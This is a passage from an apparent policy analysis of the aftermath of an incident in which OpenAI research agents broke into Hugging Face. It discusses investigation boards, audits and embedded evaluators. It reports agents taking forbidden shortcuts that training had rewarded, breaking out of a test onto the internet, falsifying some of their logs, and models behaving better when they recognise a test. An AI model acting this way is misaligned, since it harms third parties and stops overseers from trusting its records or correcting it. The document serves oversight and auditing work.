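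### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to its tests and training. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for finding forbidden shortcuts.

OpenAI stopped using the model that had driven most of the attack and began restricting its research systems' access to the internet. It plans to change training to discourage such behaviour, and is expanding its use of automated monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

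The last rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But a security tool had already issued a warning two weeks before, so faster alerts are not enough. To show that the new rule works, OpenAI could publish how many serious alerts its staff received, how many they failed to resolve in time, and how often they then paused the work.

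### How it compares with an aviation investigation

The outside team worked much faster than the NTSB usually can, publishing four weeks after agreeing the terms. The NTSB's Tempe investigation took 20 months. The team also described its own limitations in unusual detail, but by aviation's standards it lacked independence, powers and follow-up.

The NTSB decides what to examine and what to conclude, but in this investigation of AI agents, OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the report.

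METR depends on good relations with developers, and the team also disclosed a worry that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future access.

The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or compel anyone to answer. It could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Those steps were a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but they prevented the kind of rerun that Ezell and colleagues recommend. A public investigator could require the developer to preserve a copy and test it in a secure facility.

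The agreement did not cover follow-up, so the team had no role in checking OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI says its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board review them. The NTSB, by contrast, publicly grades how organisations respond to its recommendations.

The drawback of the narrow scope soon became clearer. In a letter of 9 September to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports claims that the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites. These allegations concern a wider set of events and don't contradict the outside team's account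 of the attack, but the team had no mandate to establish whether the attack was part of a pattern.

### Proposals for something more permanent

METR wants such investigations to become routine, with developers logging incidents systematically and investigating the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations, or at least review them. Investigators would examine what drove the misbehaviour and how training and use produced it. OpenAI's agreement left out most of the question about training.

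This proposal would still rely on developers to cooperate. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, LessWrong's copy of the report, wanted a neutral body with the same access as the NTSB and the same control over what it publishes. If companies would not agree to this voluntarily, the commenter suggested making it compulsory for incidents above a set severity.

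In Congress, Blumenthal used the case to argue for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he says would require independent auditing and oversight. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from a consumer group, urged Congress to open an inquiry immediately and consider stronger safeguards and independent oversight. Congress could use an inquiry to demand answers about this attack, but that would not create a permanent team to investigate future ones. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* judged in the autumn that any AI safety law might have only a remote chance of passing before the November election.

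An AI version of the NTSB would need the right to obtain logs and testimony, and the final say over its reports. Developers would have to preserve the model and its records after a serious incident. The body would also need authority over models that are not for sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

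### The case against an investigation board

Few people understand both how developers train models and how to investigate a computer break-in, and many of them work for the companies a board would examine. But the number needed may be manageable. An investigation by three people over four weeks takes about three person-months, so thirty a year would need seven or eight full-time investigators. If each investigation took ten times as much work, the board would need about 75. It would therefore have to choose its cases, as English hospitals now do, and leave simpler incidents to the developers.

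Secrecy is harder to resolve. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Investigators may need those details to explain the behaviour. As with incident reports, a board could read them in confidence and publish less, but outsiders could not then check part of its reasoning. The board could at least state whether anything important is missing, as the outside team did.

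OpenAI already faced several inquiries. The Next Web reports that House Democrats sent it 23 questions, that 15 states told it to preserve evidence, and that 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry. According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley sent another 16 questions. A board would at first add to OpenAI's work. If it produced a trusted account of the facts, others might not have to reconstruct them, but attorneys general would still need to decide whether anyone had broken the law.

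The possibility of prosecution may also stop people from talking. Blumenthal's letter says that the break-in could be considered a federal crime, so an engineer who explains why she let a test continue might be helping a prosecutor. The NTSB's legal protection covers only civil suits. A law creating an AI board could go further and bar the use of interview statements against the people who made them, while leaving the logs available to courts. Engineers could then speak more freely, and victims could still use the logs, which are the strongest evidence.

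A board's findings might also go out of date quickly. An aircraft type can fly for decades, but OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after the attack. If a report took 20 months, the model it covered might no longer be in use. The board would therefore have to issue urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB did within six weeks of the collision near Reagan airport.

Some findings would still apply after the model is replaced. With any model, a company can repeat the mistake of resuming testing before it understands a breach, or of giving its agents unsolvable tasks. Explanations of why one model acted as it did are less likely to apply to the next.

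The methods of investigation may not carry over either. Blumenthal wrote in his letter that OpenAI described Astra as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers warned that technical changes in it could make similar investigations harder. In a thread archived by The Code, one of the outside investigators also expected such work to get harder. If a new model's reasoning is no longer readable, a board could have full legal powers and the complete logs and still be unable to tell why an agent acted as it did. Lawmakers could require developers to show, before they use a new design, that investigators could reconstruct an agent's decisions.

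## Auditing AI developers

An investigation board would start work only after something had gone wrong, but an auditor could have visited OpenAI in June 2026, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The auditor could have asked two questions that testing the model would not have answered: what on-call staff should do if agents in a test reached the internet, and who could order the test stopped.

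Outside experts have tested AI models for several years. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. These tests provide evidence about what one model can or will do. For example, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide), METR's review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research, but not whether it keeps to its intended goals and limits. METR did the work unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

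An audit of the developer covers more than tests of its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and a company's decision-making interact, and that a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. A model could pass its tests and still be dangerous because engineers gave it too many permissions or a manager ignored an alarm.

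### Turning a safety framework into audit questions

A good starting point for an audit is the developer's safety framework, which describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require a framework from developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to promise. An auditor has to turn those promises into constraints and ask what evidence would show that the company enforces them. The entries below are examples for five of the ten subjects.

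| Subject | Possible constraint | Evidence of enforcement | Assumption to recheck with the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Staff must identify a dangerous capability before release | Dated results of every test, including abandoned ones | The tests still bring out the model's full ability |
| Review before use | Nobody may use a model extensively inside the company until named managers have reviewed its risks | Approval dates compared with usage logs | Internal use is less risky than public release |
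| Security | Nobody may copy an unreleased model without permission | Access records and an attempted theft by the auditor's specialists | The model cannot get round the controls itself |
| Incident response | Staff must pause work if they cannot rule out a serious breach | A sample of alerts, followed from alarm to decision | Staff can react before an agent does damage |
| Escaping oversight | Monitors must detect an agent acting outside its task | The share of planted violations that the monitors catch | The model's written reasoning is still readable |

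Suppose a developer used six models internally last year. The logs show that for five of them, managers approved the risk review before heavy use began. Engineers began using the sixth for most of their coding three weeks before anyone approved its review. An auditor who asked only whether the company had a review process would have missed this. If managers knew they were breaking the rule, the company has to enforce it better. If nobody had decided what counted as "extensive" use, which the Illinois law doesn't define, the framework needs a numerical threshold.

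The last column matters because AI developers replace their products quickly. If a company releases a model every two months, it will release at least five more before an annual auditor returns. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails, much as Leveson wants organisations to watch the assumptions behind their constraints. Auditors could periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for software settings that change every day.

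### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better because it is being audited. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

A clean test result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and follows the rule in all of those. It will break the rule in only one of every 10,000 tests, so an auditor would need about 30,000 tests, instead of 3,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

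Making tests more realistic helps, but auditors should also examine records of ordinary work from before they arrived, as the invented hospital does with its pump logs. Apollo plans to do something similar at OpenAI, where one of the claims it will assess is that models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use. This only works if the records are trustworthy, and agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of theirs. An auditor could compare a sample of an agent's logs with network records that the agent cannot alter.

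### Who hires the auditor and who checks the repairs

By late 2026, American AI developers were covered by a mixture of laws and voluntary commitments. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate these companies and the first to require annual independent audits. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to using external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host **embedded evaluators**, outside experts who work inside the company for a time.

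| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | What is published | Who checks the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Everything "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The audit rules name nobody; the next auditor could |
| White House accord | Each company | Largely up to the company | Largely up to the company | The company, unless it asks the auditor back |
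| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's" | No agreed standard | No agreed standard |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI agreed to host them; METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary | OpenAI; the evaluators had not verified them |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | OpenAI chose them | Selected models and records, and approved staff | Reports after redaction, with some results kept private | Outside the announced tasks |

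In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to Ramos. A register can keep unqualified auditors out, but it appears to leave payment, access, publication and follow-up to whichever law or contract calls for the audit. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, the version of AB 1405 before legislators in March also banned conflicts of interest and had a state agency handle reports of auditors' misconduct.

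The Illinois law is the strongest of these arrangements because a company cannot decline the audit. An auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power, a check that might have helped in the Nimrod audits. But the audit covers compliance with the law and with a framework that the developer wrote. If the framework requires only that managers read the test results before a release, the company can comply while using poor tests.

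The framework also need only cover catastrophic risks, for which Illinois sets the same high threshold as California. A developer could therefore leave out a failure like the attack on Hugging Face unless it saw the attack as a sign of something worse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a wider range of problems, including everyday errors that harm users and products that encourage addiction or self-harm.

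The developer decides what to redact from the Illinois report, although it must describe and justify each kind of redaction. Even state officials are entitled only to a redacted version. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini explains, so members of the public who suspect a redaction hides a serious failure cannot sue to find out.

Federal rules may eventually take over part of this work. Illinois can accept compliance with equivalent federal audit requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea. Under the federal draft, developers would still hire their auditors, but an auditor that was too lenient could presumably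 lose its licence.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture understands how organisations use AI because it helps businesses and governments in many industries adopt it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

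Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They said that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings.

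Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide reports that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could lose its evaluation contract, which is the client pressure Leveson warns about, and it could also have more trouble selling services that use Anthropic's models.

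Anthropic's reason for choosing Accenture is partly convincing for products in use. A consultant who has installed AI in a bank may know which errors the bank's staff will miss. But the false police tip and the visa applications came from Anthropic's own tests, where knowledge of customers helps less. Faculty may have the technical skill to examine those tests, but the conflict of interest would remain.

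It isn't clear whether Illinois would accept Accenture as an auditor. Its law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term. If the term means only owning shares, a joint business might be allowed. Legislators have until 2028 to settle this.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and the Straits Times reports that METR may take part using its own money. But critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence too, citing its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Because the field has so few experts, a developer may struggle to find auditors who understand its work and have no connection to it. It can at least disclose any connections and have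 evaluators with different connections examine the same question.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to try out an embedded evaluation. CNA reports that they had "a deep level of access", but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact it. They could not disclose the redactions on their own authority.

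OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A short return visit to repeat the original tests would have provided much better evidence. The public has neither the full findings nor an outside check on the repairs, so it has to rely on OpenAI's word that the weaknesses are fixed.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a longer programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, compares them most fully. Six researchers from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly resist control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models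 during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are better than the summer pilot's in one respect. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

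In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored a safety rule may therefore have to let the company know first. Confidential reporting systems are meant to remove the fear of being exposed to an employer in this way.

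OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now be less willing to talk to an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also has reason to be careful, because an evaluator who sees its methods may later work with a competitor, but that doesn't explain the assessments' narrow scope. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. All four could finish without showing whether staff follow the new rule on pausing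 tests after an unresolved alert. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, comes closest, because it will examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### Auditing the auditors

Reports from such different arrangements could all be called "independent", so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit proves. They consider the first level the best of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, where auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

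They also propose rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

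The proposal has about 45 contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if it succeeded. It is also mostly untested. An overseer could start by giving two audit teams the same developer's records, some with planted violations, and comparing what each team found. If an experienced team missed most of the planted violations, a clean report from that team would be weak evidence of compliance, even if its funding were independent.
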